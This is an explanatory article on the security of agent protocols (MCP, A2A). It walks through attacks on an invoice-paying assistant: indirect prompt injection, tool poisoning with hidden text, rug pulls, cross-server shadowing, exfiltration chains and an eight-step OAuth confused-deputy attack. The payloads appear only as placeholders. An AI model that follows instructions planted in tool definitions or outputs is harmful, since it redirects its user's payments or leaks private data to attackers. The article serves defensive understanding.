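# Security of Agent Communication Protocols and Tool-Calling Interfaces

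## How an agent calls tools and talks to other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and acts on other software along the way, for example by searching a mailbox or making a payment. The model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into an action and return the result. The programs need an agreed format for their messages. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers messages between agents. These protocols create a security risk because much of the text they carry comes from people the user has never dealt with, and the model reads all of it. One hostile sentence in an email can make an agent do something its user did not want.

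### From one connector per service to a shared protocol

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to read a calendar wrote a connector for that specific assistant and calendar. Connecting n applications to m services this way takes n × m connectors, all of which need maintenance. A shared protocol reduces the number to roughly n + m, since each application and each service implements the protocol once. AI Central's newsletter article *MCP* gives the example of ten applications and a hundred tools, which could need a thousand separate integrations. By the same arithmetic, a shared protocol needs 110. Anthropic gave this as the reason for the protocol at its launch. A shared protocol also saves attackers work, because a hostile server, once written, can work with any application that supports the standard.

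*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the idea for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed it to Justin Spahr-Summers. The two spent the next few months building it at Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded together (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects and leaves technical direction to MCP's maintainers. Under MCP's governance rules, changes to the specification start as written proposals. A group of core maintainers votes on them, and the two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto the outcome. No company holds a maintainer seat, but both lead maintainers worked for Anthropic during 2026, so the company still had influence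 after the transfer.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report on a talk Soria Parra gave in September 2026, says Claude handled over 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible integrations in the first quarter of the year. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives only a ratio for ChatGPT, whose users made 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January. The MCP project counted 10,000 active servers in December 2025, while Anthropic's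 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports just over 950 in the company's own directory in July 2026.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application that contains the model, such as a chat program or code editor. It connects to servers and controls which calls are allowed. A server is a program that offers tools or data to a host, on the same machine or over the network. Each client is a part of the host that uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients.

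This one-to-one pairing serves a security purpose. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. This separation holds between servers but not inside the host, which collects what all the clients return and passes it to a single model.

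A server publishes a tool definition for every tool it offers. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, the definition includes a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts and their types. A server can add a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are hints such as "this tool only reads". The model uses the name, description and input schema to work out what the tool is for and when to call it. The server's developer writes the description, and the protocol has no step that compares it with what the tool's code does. The tool output is what the tool returns after a call, and it usually enters the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next words.

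Suppose a small firm uses an assistant to handle its bills. The host connects to one MCP server for mail, whose `read_message` tool fetches an email, and another for payments, whose `send_payment` tool transfers money. An employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice emailed by the firm's paper supplier. The assistant has to read the email, find the amount and account number, and order the transfer. The supplier's text therefore enters the model's context, even though the supplier has no login on the host and uses no agent protocol.

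### One tool call from start to finish

In version 2026-07-28 of the protocol, the host first has each client send a `tools/list` request. The mail server and the payment server return their tool definitions and specify how long the client may cache the list. If a server's tools change later, it can notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. The host places the definitions in the model's context next to the employee's request.

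The model picks a tool by writing a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in its arguments. At this point nothing has happened outside the host. The host reads the text, decides whether to allow the call, and has the client for the mail server send a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_message",
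    "arguments": { "message_id": "msg-118" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "accounts-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, a general convention for one program to ask another to run a named function. The server repeats the `id` in its reply so that the client can match the two. The `method` field gives the kind of request, here a tool call. Inside `params`, `name` selects the tool and `arguments` holds the input, in the format defined by the tool's input schema. The `_meta` block gives the protocol version, the client's name and version, and the optional features the client supports. When the message travels over the web, the client also copies the method and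 the tool name into the request's headers, so network equipment can route or block the request without reading the body.

The reply follows the layout in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Invoice 2041. Due: 1,200 euros. Pay to: [SUPPLIER ACCOUNT]"
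      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

`resultType` marks the answer as finished, `content` holds the tool output, and `isError` would be true if the tool had run and failed. The host copies the text into the context. The model reads it and writes a second call, to `send_payment`, with the amount and the account number, and the host passes that call to the payment server. The server receives the amount, the account number and the firm's credential but not the email, so it cannot determine whether the account number came from the employee, the supplier or somebody else.

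A person can still stop the payment if the host offers the chance. The specification recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls, and that the client show the arguments to the user before sending them. Both are recommendations (SHOULD) rather than requirements (MUST), so a host that pays without asking can still conform. The payment server can also ask for confirmation by answering the call with the result type `input_required` and a question. The host then puts the question to the employee, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

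Until July 2026, a client using Model Context Protocol over the web could not begin with a tool call. According to the protocol's release candidate announcement, the client and server first had to agree on a version and features in a handshake. The server then issued a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request and which tied the client to the machine that had issued it. An operator with many machines had to send each client back to the same one or give all of them access to a shared session store. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions first among the major changes. The protocol is now stateless, meaning that every request carries its own version and feature list, so any machine can answer it.

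Servers still need to remember information between calls. A payment server that prepares a transfer in one call and sends it in the next returns a handle, such as `draft-17`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as an improvement because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. The change also puts an identifier that was previously hidden from the model into text that the model reads and writes, which has its own security effects.

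### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A well-built conventional program keeps commands and data apart. When a payment system stores a supplier's name in a database, it passes the command and the name separately, so the database does not execute the name, whatever characters it contains. A language model instead receives the host's standing instructions, the employee's request, the tool definitions and the email as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes its continuation from the whole sequence. Hosts mark the different parts, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than an email's. Training can make this tendency strong, but no separate mechanism enforces it. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that an attacker has placed in a web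 page, an email or a calendar event.

Stripping every instruction out of incoming mail would not help much, because the assistant has to act on some of them. The useful part of an invoice is an instruction to pay a certain amount into a certain account by a certain date. A supplier's proper request differs from an attacker's in who is entitled to make it, and the assistant cannot determine that from the wording alone.

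Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never types anything into the host. In the invoice case, the email might contain a line such as `[PLACEHOLDER: text asking the assistant to use a different account]`. If the model complies, every protocol message is still well formed. The mail server has returned the email unaltered and the payment server has carried out a valid call from an authorised client, so neither has a bug to fix.

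The damage depends on what else the host has connected. The annotations post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack with a malicious calendar description, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Redirecting a payment requires only untrusted text and a tool that moves money. Because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, the post concludes that the risk belongs to the session as a whole. The mail server is harmless on its own, but it gives an attacker a route to the firm's bank account when the payment server is also connected.

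Some servers also supply instructions on purpose. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced a public test version of "skills", written guidance for longer jobs that a server publishes beside its tools. Claude loads a skill when a task calls for it, and any update by the server's developer changes the skill Claude loads. A model that ignored every instruction from a server could not use skills, so the choice of which servers to trust matters more with this feature.

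### Messages between agents

MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A connects it to other agents, which may run on another company's machines and use another company's model. Google released A2A in April 2025. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* dates version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, where it joined MCP, to 17 August. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April of that year. In the exchange described in AI Central's *Protocols in Production*, one agent reads another's agent card, which describes that agent and its skills, then creates a task for it. The second agent works on the task and sends back status updates, but keeps its memory and tools private. The firm's assistant could use A2A to query a wrong amount with the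 supplier's billing agent, then use MCP to pay once the two agree. The billing agent's answer would enter the assistant's context as text, just as the email did, and could also contain planted instructions. The two protocols are also becoming less distinct, because an MCP server can now accept a long-running task and return the result later.

### Tokens, hashes, codes and signatures

When the client calls the payment server, it must prove that it may spend the firm's money. It commonly does so with a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The server checks that the token is valid, but not how the sender got it, so a thief who copies the token can use it until it expires or the firm cancels it. A handle can also work for whoever holds it. If a server has no login, anyone who presents `draft-17` gets the draft, so the MCP documentation advises such servers to generate unguessable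 handles and limit their lifetime.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one digit of the account number on an invoice produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the firm keeps an invoice's hash, it can later detect whether the file has changed. The hash does not show who changed the file, and an attacker who can replace both the invoice and the stored hash will go unnoticed.

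A message authentication code closes that gap by using a secret key. The sender computes a check value from the message and the key, and a receiver with the same key repeats the computation and compares the results. An attacker without the key cannot produce a matching value. This works well when the same party creates and checks the code. For example, the payment server can attach a code to a handle, and any of its machines can later confirm that the handle is genuine. The code proves less when two parties share the key, because either could have made it. If the firm and its bank share a key and dispute a payment order, an auditor cannot tell which of them made the order's code.

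A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The supplier signs the invoice with a private key that only the supplier holds. Anyone with the matching public key, such as the firm, a bank or an auditor, can check the signature but cannot use that key to forge one. The checker must already know which public key is the supplier's, or an attacker can sign with their own key and pass it off as the supplier's. A valid signature shows which key signed the invoice and that nobody has altered the invoice since. An invoice containing planted instructions still passes the check if the instructions were there when the supplier's system signed it.

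## Threat models: who could attack and what must be trusted

A signature on an invoice reveals tampering by a thief but not fraud by a dishonest employee at the supplier, so its value depends on who is attacking. Security engineers write down their assumptions about attackers in a threat model. It lists the assets to protect, the adversaries who might attack them, what each adversary can do, and which parts of the system the engineers assume they can trust. The model doesn't cover attacks through those trusted parts, so the list of them deserves a close look.

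In the invoice example, the assets are the firm's money, the contents of its mailbox and the bearer tokens that its clients hold. The firm also needs a reliable record of who ordered each payment, in case of a dispute. It has to trust the host, which stores the tokens and controls which calls go through, and the computer the host runs on. It has to trust the payment server too, because a malicious one could take the money. The firm also has to trust code it never sees. According to the Model Context Protocol's disclosure policy, many vulnerabilities come from patterns or transport code that several official development kits share, so one mistake can affect many products.

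The model is harder to classify as trusted or untrusted, because it acts on text that strangers wrote and so can help an attacker without being malicious itself. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a server for the company's password and key storage product, puts the underlying AI model out of scope. That is reasonable for a company that supplies only the server, but the firm paying the invoice can't reasonably exclude the model, because most of the attacks on its payment pass through it.

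### Instructions hidden in a tool definition

Suppose the firm connects a third server, a free currency converter, because some suppliers bill in dollars. The converter's author wants to read the firm's mail. The author has no access to the mail server, but the model reads the definitions from every connected server, so the author can write the attack into one:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
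  "description": "Converts an amount into another currency. [PLACEHOLDER: instructions to the model]",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" },
      "note": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Optional label. [PLACEHOLDER: more instructions to the model]"
      }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "currency"]
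  }
}
```

This attack is called tool poisoning. The converter's definition enters the context alongside those of `read_message` and `send_payment`. The employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice priced in dollars. The model reads the email, determines that it needs an exchange rate, and checks the converter's definition to see how to call it. If it treats the planted text as part of the tool's normal instructions, it copies passages from the mailbox into `note`. The host then sends them to the converter's author as an ordinary argument. MCP's separation between servers does not prevent this, because the model itself copies the mailbox text into the call to the converter.

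The employee approved the converter, but perhaps without seeing this text. Many clients do not display full tool definitions, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025). Even a full display may not reveal the text. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes attackers who hide text with zero-width characters, which take up no space on a screen but still reach the model.

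The second placeholder is there because a filter might check only the main description. Shen and colleagues call attacks on the rest of the definition "full schema poisoning". Parameter titles, default values and the list of required arguments can all carry text, and researchers at the security company CyberArk got a model to follow instructions in an extra field that the original tool did not declare. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, uses the term differently, for changes to a tool's structure, such as hidden parameters and altered return types.

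### A definition that changes after approval

A careful employee might read the converter's whole definition before connecting it, but its author can get past that check by publishing an honest definition first and replacing it later, which is called a rug pull. The current specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a sample tool list with a cache lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes). After that, the client can fetch the list again, and the new text replaces the text the employee approved. The cache setting controls only how fresh the list is, so somebody still has to notice the change and ask the employee to approve it again.

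The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in its information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a connected server can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without fresh approval. Shen and colleagues go further, writing in March 2026 that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. Gaire and colleagues cite an analysis by Manish Bhatt and others that traces rug pulls to four causes: a server's logic can change at any time, nobody checks it continuously, a change triggers no new approval, and the user already trusts the server.

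A tool can become malicious even if its author is honest. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, a developer approves a calculator server, and six months later an attacker takes over its maintainer's account and adds instructions to the tool's description for stealing cloud credentials. The developer has no reason to look at the description again. In another scenario, a trusted server's domain name expires and an attacker buys it. An attacker can also change a server's code without changing the tool's definition. Comparing the hash of the current definition with the hash of the approved version would expose the altered calculator but miss a change made only to the code.

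### One server interfering with another

The currency converter's definition can include instructions for filling in `send_payment`, a tool that belongs to another server. The host has put both definitions in one context, where nothing stops one server's text from affecting how the model uses another server's tools. When the employee next pays an invoice, the model may enter an account number that the converter's author supplied.

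This is tool shadowing, and it is hard to trace because the converter never runs during the payment. The payment server logs a valid call from the right client, and nothing in that log connects the loss to the converter. Shen and colleagues give the example of a weather server whose description contains an instruction to add a hidden recipient to every email. The mail logs then show only normal use of the mail tool.

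Researchers have combined shadowing with a rug pull. According to the NSA, they connected a malicious server to a client that already used a trusted third-party server for WhatsApp. The malicious server advertised a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. Its tool descriptions then led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The NSA lists this demonstration under real-world security issues, but it shows only that the two techniques work together and is not evidence that criminals use them.

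An attacker can also give a malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one. The 25 November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends that tool names be unique within a server, so two servers can both offer `send_payment`, and the host has to select which one receives the call. The NSA warns that software that looks up names in both public registries and local code may resolve a collision unpredictably and load an attacker's code. Clients often cannot specify exactly which tool to call.

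A host can remove that ambiguity by putting the server's name in front of each tool's name. Lookalike tools with different names are harder to deal with. The model may choose a tool called `pay_supplier_invoice` over `send_payment` because its name and description are closer to the employee's request. Shen and colleagues classify this separately as preference manipulation, in which the tool's author packs its description with likely search terms or phrases such as "most secure". Every sentence in such a description can look like ordinary advertising, so a filter for hidden commands may miss it.

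### Hostile text in a tool output

Poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing all require someone to have connected the attacker's server to the host. But the sender of a fraudulent invoice can attempt indirect prompt injection with only the firm's email address. Reviewing tool definitions cannot catch this attack, because the planted text is in an invoice written after the employee approved the mail server.

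Many other sources can carry the same kind of text, including web pages, shared documents and customer records. Text planted in a database can affect every later session that retrieves the record. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that the danger may grow when one server calls another to build its answer, because the user approved only the first server.

A malicious server can use its outputs in this way too. The converter could keep a harmless definition and put its instructions in the reply that contains the exchange rate. Because it receives the arguments of every call, it could do this only for amounts above 50,000 euros, and tests with small sums would not reveal the attack.

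An output can also affect models beyond the first one that reads it. If the assistant summarises an email and passes the summary to a second agent, text planted in the email can survive into the summary, where it looks like the assistant's own words. The NSA therefore advises treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component the organisation has already vetted.

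### Chains of tools and the lethal trifecta

Stealing data usually takes a chain of tool calls, whereas redirecting a payment takes one hostile text and one tool. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a paper on software for tracking MCP threats, describes three phases of data theft, taken from work by Zhao and colleagues. In the firm's case, the assistant first reads an email with planted instructions (ingestion). It then uses `read_message` to fetch older messages that contain bank details (collection). Last, it passes those details to a tool that sends them to the attacker (disclosure). Each tool works normally throughout. The firm may not have a tool that looks suited to disclosure, but if `send_payment` accepts a reference line, the assistant could transfer one cent to the attacker and put the stolen text in the reference.

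Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test for such chains: no agent should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A mailbox supplies the first two, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Any tool that makes a web request can supply the third. So can a host that loads an image or shows the user a link to click, because the address of the image or link can contain the stolen text.

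GitHub's MCP server had all three capabilities by itself. It could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, read the user's private code, and create pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can see. Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model as easy to mislead as before. That fix works when one vendor controls the whole product, but it doesn't help a user who combines one company's mail server with another company's web browser, because neither company can see the combination.

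The risk therefore depends on the session as a whole. Suppose a firm approves the mail server on Monday, when the assistant has no tool that reaches outside and the host displays only plain text. A hostile email can cause a false summary, but it cannot get data out. On Tuesday the firm approves a tool for fetching web pages. The mail server has not changed and the new tool holds no private data, yet the assistant can now leak the mailbox. With ten servers, a reviewer would have to consider each server alone and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. The review should also include tools that came with the host. In the calendar attack that the protocol's maintainers discuss, the decisive tool ran code, and Model Context Protocol notes that it would have been just as dangerous built into the host.

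### Five positions for an attacker

The attacks on the invoice start from different places, and the starting place determines what the attacker can do.

| Adversary | What the adversary controls | A route to the firm's money or data |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious server author | The definitions, outputs and code of one server | Poisoned text in the currency converter |
| Intruder in an honest server | The same, plus that server's good name and stored credentials | Transfers ordered from inside the payment server |
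| Outsider who supplies content | An email, web page or document | Planted text in an invoice |
| Network attacker | Messages in transit, where encryption is missing or badly configured | A changed account number or a copied bearer token |
| Malicious client | A program that connects to a server | Direct calls to a payment server that asks for no login |

What a malicious author can do depends largely on where the server runs. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a local server usually starts as a subprocess of the host with the same privileges as the user. If the firm installs the converter on the employee's computer without a sandbox, its code can open the employee's files directly, without misleading a model. A remote converter can attack only through the text it sends and the arguments it receives.

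An intruder in the payment server could bypass the model more easily than fool it, because the server can already move money. The host would see only the replies the intruder chose to return. The coalition also points out that servers often store credentials for several services together, which makes an honest, popular server an attractive target.

Encryption in transit, normally through TLS (which secures HTTPS websites), blocks most of what a network attacker can do. The NSA notes that MCP relies on this encryption but cannot enforce or check it at the protocol level. Encryption also protects messages only in transit, so a tool definition that was poisoned before it was sent arrives unchanged.

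A malicious client is easy to overlook because its victim is the server. Shen and colleagues observe that a server describes its tools to any client that connects, and an intruder can learn from names like `grant_admin` what to try next. A client may also trick a server that acts for many users into using someone else's permission, which makes the server a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* warns of a related mistake, in which a server accepts tokens issued for a different service.

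Gaire and colleagues sort adversaries by identity into malicious developers, supply-chain attackers who tamper with installers or updates, insiders, and possibly organised or state-sponsored groups. Identity helps in judging how much money and patience an attacker has. The attacker's position is more useful to a designer, because anyone who registers an expired domain gains the same powers over the server. An insider may hold several positions at once. For example, an employee of the firm can write to the shared mailbox, run a client and perhaps edit the list of approved servers.

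### Where the published threat models disagree

MCP-38 is the most detailed threat model. Shen and colleagues asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust on each of four surfaces: the client, the server, the protocol and the user's interaction with the agent. They compared the results with existing lists of software risks and dropped candidate threats for which they found no evidence from a laboratory or live systems. They then sorted the remaining 38 threats by the kind of remedy needed, so tool poisoning, which calls for checks on tool definitions, is in a different category from rug pulls, which call for cryptographic proof of identity and integrity.

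Each of the 38 also carries one or more letters from STRIDE, a checklist from a 1999 Microsoft paper by Kohnfelder and Garg. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the invoice, spoofing would be a server posing as the real payment server, and tampering would be a changed account number. Repudiation would be somebody denying they ordered a payment when no record can prove otherwise. A leaked mailbox is information disclosure, a payment server swamped with requests is denial of service, and a read-only user who sends money has elevated their privilege.

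Engineers designed STRIDE for programs that follow fixed logic, and some attacks on agents fit its categories awkwardly. Shen and colleagues classify tool poisoning as tampering and cross-server shadowing as spoofing and elevation of privilege, though both attacks can use the same planted sentence. They classify indirect prompt injection as information disclosure, which fits an injection that steals the contents of a mailbox but not an email that redirects a payment. STRIDE classifies attacks by the harm they cause, and planted text can cause almost any harm that the connected tools allow.

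The evidence for the 38 threats is also uneven. For approval fatigue, where a user sees so many requests that they stop reading them, the only primary source in the catalogue's main table is a general list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Shen and colleagues also compared the catalogue with five security tools and reported that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats. Their comparison table names only ten distinct threats, and it omits indirect prompt injection.

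The Coalition for Secure AI sorts threats into twelve categories: identity, access control, input checking, the line between data and instructions, confidentiality, integrity, transport, network isolation, trust boundaries, resource limits, supply chain and logging. It refers to almost forty threats, but its numbered list ends at 34. It classes seven of these as specific to MCP, eight as familiar threats that take a new form in MCP, and 19 as conventional, so more than half of the list is ordinary computer security. It treats rug pulls as conventional attacks on software updates, whereas Shen and colleagues say they have no counterpart in the OWASP lists. The disagreement matters in practice because the coalition's view suggests that existing controls on software updates would do much to prevent rug pulls, but a remote server can change its tools without the firm installing anything.

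The coalition's paper is also the clearest about how trust varies with the set-up. When everything runs on one computer, security depends on that computer. When a remote server serves a single firm, security depends on the cloud provider and on proper authentication between client and server. A server shared by many customers must also isolate them from one another. The paper criticises MCP for an "optimistic trust model" between client and server, and suggests running servers in protected hardware that even the machine's operator cannot inspect. Such hardware reduces the number of parties that must be trusted, but it does not fix vulnerabilities in the programs it runs. General model safety is out of scope except where it affects security.

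Gaire and colleagues place most of their trust in the host, which they treat as the security boundary and policy enforcement point. They report that human approval of tool calls is often the only defence against harmful actions. They exclude attacks on the model, such as tampering with its weights, unless these affect the protocol directly. They list eight categories of security threat and four of safety problem. One of the safety categories covers planted instructions, but others include mistakes that can happen without an attacker. If the assistant misreads 1,200 euros as 12,000, the firm loses money even though everyone was honest. The other threat models barely cover such errors, although a spending limit would contain both the mistake and the fraud.

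The NSA's sheet is a guide for organisations and has no formal list of adversaries. It describes eight areas of concern, from access control and approval to logging and denial of service, and recommends placing agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones. It also advises signing each message and adding an expiry time to stop an attacker from replaying it. These measures would hinder a network attacker but not a malicious server, which can sign its own poisoned tool definition. The sheet draws on the November 2025 version of MCP and was published in May 2026. Two months later, MCP dropped sessions, so the sheet's warnings about stolen session identifiers now apply mainly to older systems, while those about bearer tokens still hold.

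The NSA tells organisations to prefer local servers for private data to reduce the risk of leaks, but the Coalition for Secure AI considers local servers suitable for development and personal use and doubts that they offer enough isolation for production systems with sensitive data. The NSA is concerned about a remote operator seeing private data, while the coalition is concerned about a local program having too much access to the system it runs on. A firm that can inspect a server's code and run it in a sandbox has good reason to follow the NSA's advice. A firm that downloads an unknown package and gives it full privileges gains little by running it locally.

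No shared threat model resolves these differences yet. According to Model Context Protocol, MCP's Security Interest Group is responsible for developing one, with layers for identity, control over callers, runtime behaviour, enforcement and auditing.

### What a list of threats can establish

A threat model can establish that an attack is possible by showing that the adversary can write to a certain field, the host passes that field to the model, and no protocol rule stops the model from acting on it. MCP-38 has four more entries than the coalition's list largely because the two lists divide threats differently, so the difference in length doesn't by itself show that more attacks are possible. The firm also can't use either count to estimate how likely a fraudulent invoice is to succeed.

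Risk scores can hide this gap. In *MCPThreatHive*, Shen and colleagues calculate a base score from four factors:

R = 0.35L + 0.30S + 0.20I + 0.15D

L is the severity of the harm, S the attack success rate, I how long the effect lasts and D how easy the attack is, each on a scale up to 1. For direct prompt injection, where the hostile instructions arrive in the user's own input, they set L = 6/7, S = 0.85, I = 0.75 and D = 1, which gives 0.855. They multiply this by 1.2 because the attack works on the model's reasoning, and by 10 to get a familiar scale. The result is 10.26, which they cap at 10.0 and label critical.

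The worked example does not tie its success rate of 0.85 to any model or host. Halving that rate lowers the final score to 8.73, which counts as high instead of critical. The weights are also defaults that each organisation can change. The formula is useful for deciding what to examine first. To learn its own assistant's success rate, the firm would have to run the attack against it, and that test would not measure how often attackers attempt the attack.

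## Weaknesses found by reading the specifications

Some of MCP's weaknesses come from what the protocol's rules permit, or from protections that the rules recommend but don't require. These weaknesses exist however the model behaves, so they can be established without measuring a success rate. The clearest example is authorization, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional for every implementation. A payment server that lets any program on the internet call `send_payment` can therefore still conform. A web server that restricts access should follow the protocol's authorization rules, while a local server should read its credentials from its environment, the settings that the computer passes to a program when it starts.

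### How a client gets permission

The authorization rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. When the assistant's client first contacts the payment server without a token, the server refuses the request and returns the address of a metadata document. The document names the authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens for the payment server. The client opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser, supplying a client ID that identifies the program asking for access and a redirect address to which the browser should return. If the employee approves, the authorization server sends the browser to that address with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a bearer token that it attaches to every later request.

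An attacker who intercepts the authorization code might try to exchange it before the client does. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) guards against this. The client generates a secret, sends only its hash at the start of the login, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to abandon the login if the authorization server does not advertise support for it.

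### A proxy that lends out its user's permission

Suppose the payment server is a proxy, which moves money by calling the bank's own interface. The bank also uses OAuth and knows the payment server by one fixed client ID, `payments-proxy`, whichever customer or client is behind the request. The confused-deputy attack in Model Context Protocol's security guidance needs three more conditions. The payment server lets any client register itself and get an ID automatically, a feature called dynamic client registration. The bank leaves a cookie in the employee's browser to remember that they approved `payments-proxy`. The payment server also does not ask the employee about each new client before sending the browser on to the bank. The attack then runs as follows:

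1. The employee connects the assistant to the payment server. The bank asks for approval, the employee agrees, and the bank sets its cookie.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the payment server and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The employee clicks the link. The payment server sends the browser to the bank under its usual ID, `payments-proxy`.
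5. The bank finds its cookie and skips the approval page.
6. The bank returns the browser to the payment server, which issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's redirect address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token.
8. The attacker can now order payments as the employee.

The bank acted correctly, since the employee had approved `payments-proxy`. The payment server is the confused deputy, because it used that approval for a client the employee had never heard of. PKCE does not stop the attack, because the attacker started this login and knows the secret.

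To prevent the attack, the payment server must ask the user for approval itself before it involves the bank. It must keep a list of the client IDs that each user has approved and check it before each login through the bank. If a client is not on the list, the server must show a page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the redirect address. The server uses a random value, called `state`, to confirm that the browser coming back from the bank belongs to a login the user approved. It must store that value only after the user approves, or an attacker's link could bypass the page. The page helps only if the user reads it, and the redirect address is a better clue than the name, because a client that registers itself can choose a reassuring name.

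The July 2026 version deprecates dynamic registration, but products can keep using it for at least twelve months. According to Model Context Protocol, the attack still works on proxies that support dynamic registration. In the replacement, a client's ID is a web address where the client publishes its name and redirect addresses. This proves that the client controls the domain, but an attacker can own a domain too. The same eight-step attack would work on a proxy that accepts clients from any domain and skips its own approval page, except that the attacker would publish a document instead of registering a client.

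The replacement is also weak for clients on the user's own computer, which commonly receive their authorization codes at a `localhost` redirect address. Another program on that computer can present the genuine client's ID and listen at a different `localhost` address, so the user sees the genuine client's name. Authorization servers must display the redirect address's hostname, but it is `localhost` for both programs.

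### Tokens issued for another service

To call the bank, the payment server must get a separate token from the bank's authorization server. MCP forbids the easier option of forwarding the token received from the client, which is known as token passthrough. If the server did this, the bank's logs would show the request as coming from someone other than the payment server. A client with a token valid at the bank could also call the bank directly, avoiding any spending limits the payment server applies.

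Each server must also check a token's audience, meaning the service the token was issued for. Otherwise, if the firm's mail server and payment server trust the same authorization server, a dishonest mail server could use the token it receives from the assistant to access the payment server. To make this check possible, the client names the intended server in a `resource` parameter whenever it requests a code or token.

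According to the Model Context Protocol specification, however, the parameter binds a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the parameter either way. If the authorization server ignores it, the payment server must confirm in some other way that it is the token's intended audience, or reject the token. An audience check also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen payment token at the payment server.

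What a thief can do with a stolen token depends on its scopes, the permissions it carries. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that the server tell the client which scopes a request needs. If the server doesn't, the client asks for every scope in the server's published list. The rationale is that a general-purpose client cannot judge what each scope is for, and the user can still refuse. The list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use. If a developer lists every scope, including permission to send money, clients will request that permission even for users who only want to read a balance.

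### Addresses supplied by a hostile server

During login, the client fetches several URLs before anyone has approved anything. The server supplies the URL of its metadata document, that document supplies the authorization server's URL, and the authorization server's metadata supplies more. A malicious server can set any of these to an address inside the client's network. The client then makes a request that the attacker could not make from outside, which is called server-side request forgery.

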